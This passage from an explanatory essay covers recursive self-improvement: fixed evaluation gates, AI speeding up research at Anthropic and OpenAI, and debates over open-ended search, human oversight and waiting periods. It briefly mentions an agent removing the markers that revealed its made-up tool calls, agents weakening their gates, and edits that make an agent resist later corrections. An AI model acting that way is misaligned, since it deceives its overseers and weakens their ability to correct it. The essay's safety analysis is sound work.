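With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of edits. If the error starts at 40%, the best rule in the permitted family has an error of 10%, and τ is two percentage points, the agent can adopt at most 15 edits. The guarantee fails if the agent can weaken the gates, so the gates, like the evaluator, belong outside the edit boundary.

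*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to safety training. If an agent's edits make it less responsive to later updates, people's corrections may no longer change how it behaves in new situations. A builder could check whether each new version still learns from a small set of corrections.

### A laboratory that automates its research

People use "recursive self-improvement" to describe both scaffolds that rewrite their own code around an existing model and laboratories that use AI to help train new models. The laboratories also use large computing clusters and have staff who decide what to try. Some AI companies apply the term to any contribution by AI to improving models, while others mean a fully autonomous process, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer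 scientist at Cornell University, says in the article that self-improvement in the broad sense has gone on for years, because researchers use each generation of models to write code for the next.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In one repeated test, the models had to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Their average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

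In that test, people chose the goal and the measure of success. Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive path. A separate Claude model judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

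OpenAI's figures are similarly uneven. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI published a second set of measurements in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' summary of these measurements, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, up from 13% in March, and 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

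These figures measure activity and success on single tasks. The evaluation group METR tried to measure the overall pace at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

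This is much stronger evidence of acceleration than any experiment with scaffolds has produced. But it compares one period with an earlier one, so it does not establish that the next models will bring another doubling. Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that explains why they might not. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

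If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research overall goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time at all, research would go only five times as fast. To keep accelerating, a laboratory has to keep shrinking the part that AI does not speed up. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

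Anthropic considers three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI does most of the work while people set the direction, or AI systems build their successors by themselves. It thinks a stall is unlikely and the evidence points towards the second. In the third, computing power would largely determine the pace, and small flaws in a model's goals could compound with each generation. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

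### The case for open-ended search

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, has long argued for letting AI take over more of its own design. In *AI-GAs* (2019), he observed that learned components tend to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning. Image-recognition systems, for example, once relied on visual features chosen by people and now learn their own. If the same happens to the design of agents, keeping parts of an agent hand-designed will eventually hold it back. Clune and his colleagues want safeguards around the search, such as the sandboxes and fixed evaluators in their experiments, and suggest directing self-improvement towards safety as well as ability. Small experiments can also expose failures while they are still harmless, as when an agent removed the markers that revealed its made-up tool calls.

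Clune also co-wrote one of the main warnings about this approach, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020), which describes a tension between control and creativity. People run an open-ended search to find things they could not have designed, so they cannot know beforehand what it will find. Tight constraints make the results safer but rule out some of the discoveries that justify the search. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adds that such a system keeps changing, so evidence that it was safe at one time may not apply later.

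These arguments are strong reasons not to rely only on tests for known dangers, but they are weaker objections to limits that hold whatever the search finds. For example, nobody can predict which proof a Lean agent will write, but the trusted runtime still rejects every invalid one. However, most properties people care about, such as honesty or refusing to help criminals, have no checker like Lean.

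### Keeping people in the loop

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, instead recommend training AI systems to be good research partners, so that people and AI improve together at every stage from forming ideas to running experiments. They argue this would be faster and safer than trying to remove people from the process. Anthropic's figures on research decisions give the claim about speed some support, since the models rarely improved on a choice that was already good.

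This advantage may not last, because the same figures show the models getting better at such decisions. People may then slow the work down, and a company that leaves them out could move ahead. Weston and Foerster's argument about safety depends on people understanding the research well enough to notice when it goes wrong, not on their being faster.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that people could keep control of such a process. His *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) surveys the limits on self-improving software, including physical limits on any computer's speed and storage. In the growth model, these limits mean that r must eventually fall below 1. But they offer little protection, because a system could greatly exceed human ability while staying far below them. Yampolskiy has since argued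 that people cannot reliably control an AI much more intelligent than they are. If he is right, a limit on a system's ability protects people only if it is low enough, and nobody knows how to choose that level.

### Slowing down or stopping

By autumn 2026, some leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for slower AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the growth in AI's abilities so that risk prevention could keep up.

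Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislating speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He opposes a complete stop because he believes that AI can be built safely and would bring great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

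One clear merit of a waiting period is that it stops rounds from becoming ever shorter, although it does not make r any smaller. It does little while new models take months to develop, but it would matter much more if development sped up. A laboratory in which each model helps to build the next could go through at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, and at most six with a 60-day wait.

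Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. OpenAI's experience suggests that restricting one model can shift work to others. In the week after OpenAI tightened security for its Astra models in August, the computing power it allocated to them fell by 59.2%, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop.

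Critics who want AI development to stop consider such measures far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is not enough. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days in total.

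Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for a pause in more detail. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

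The disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to make very capable AI safe and whether rival countries can verify that the others have stopped. Lifland's plan requires more confidence in verification than Anthropic expresses in its June essay, which describes training runs as far easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI commits to slowing or stopping when it cannot sufficiently safeguard a system. Each company would judge for itself whether its conditions had been met, and both have commercial reasons to continue.

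None of these proposals is aimed mainly at scaffolds. Anthropic's waiting period applies to each new model that advances the frontier, so agents built on an older model could keep rewriting their own code during the wait. A speed limit for self-modifying code agents would have to restrict how often a new version may start editing its successor, whatever model it uses.
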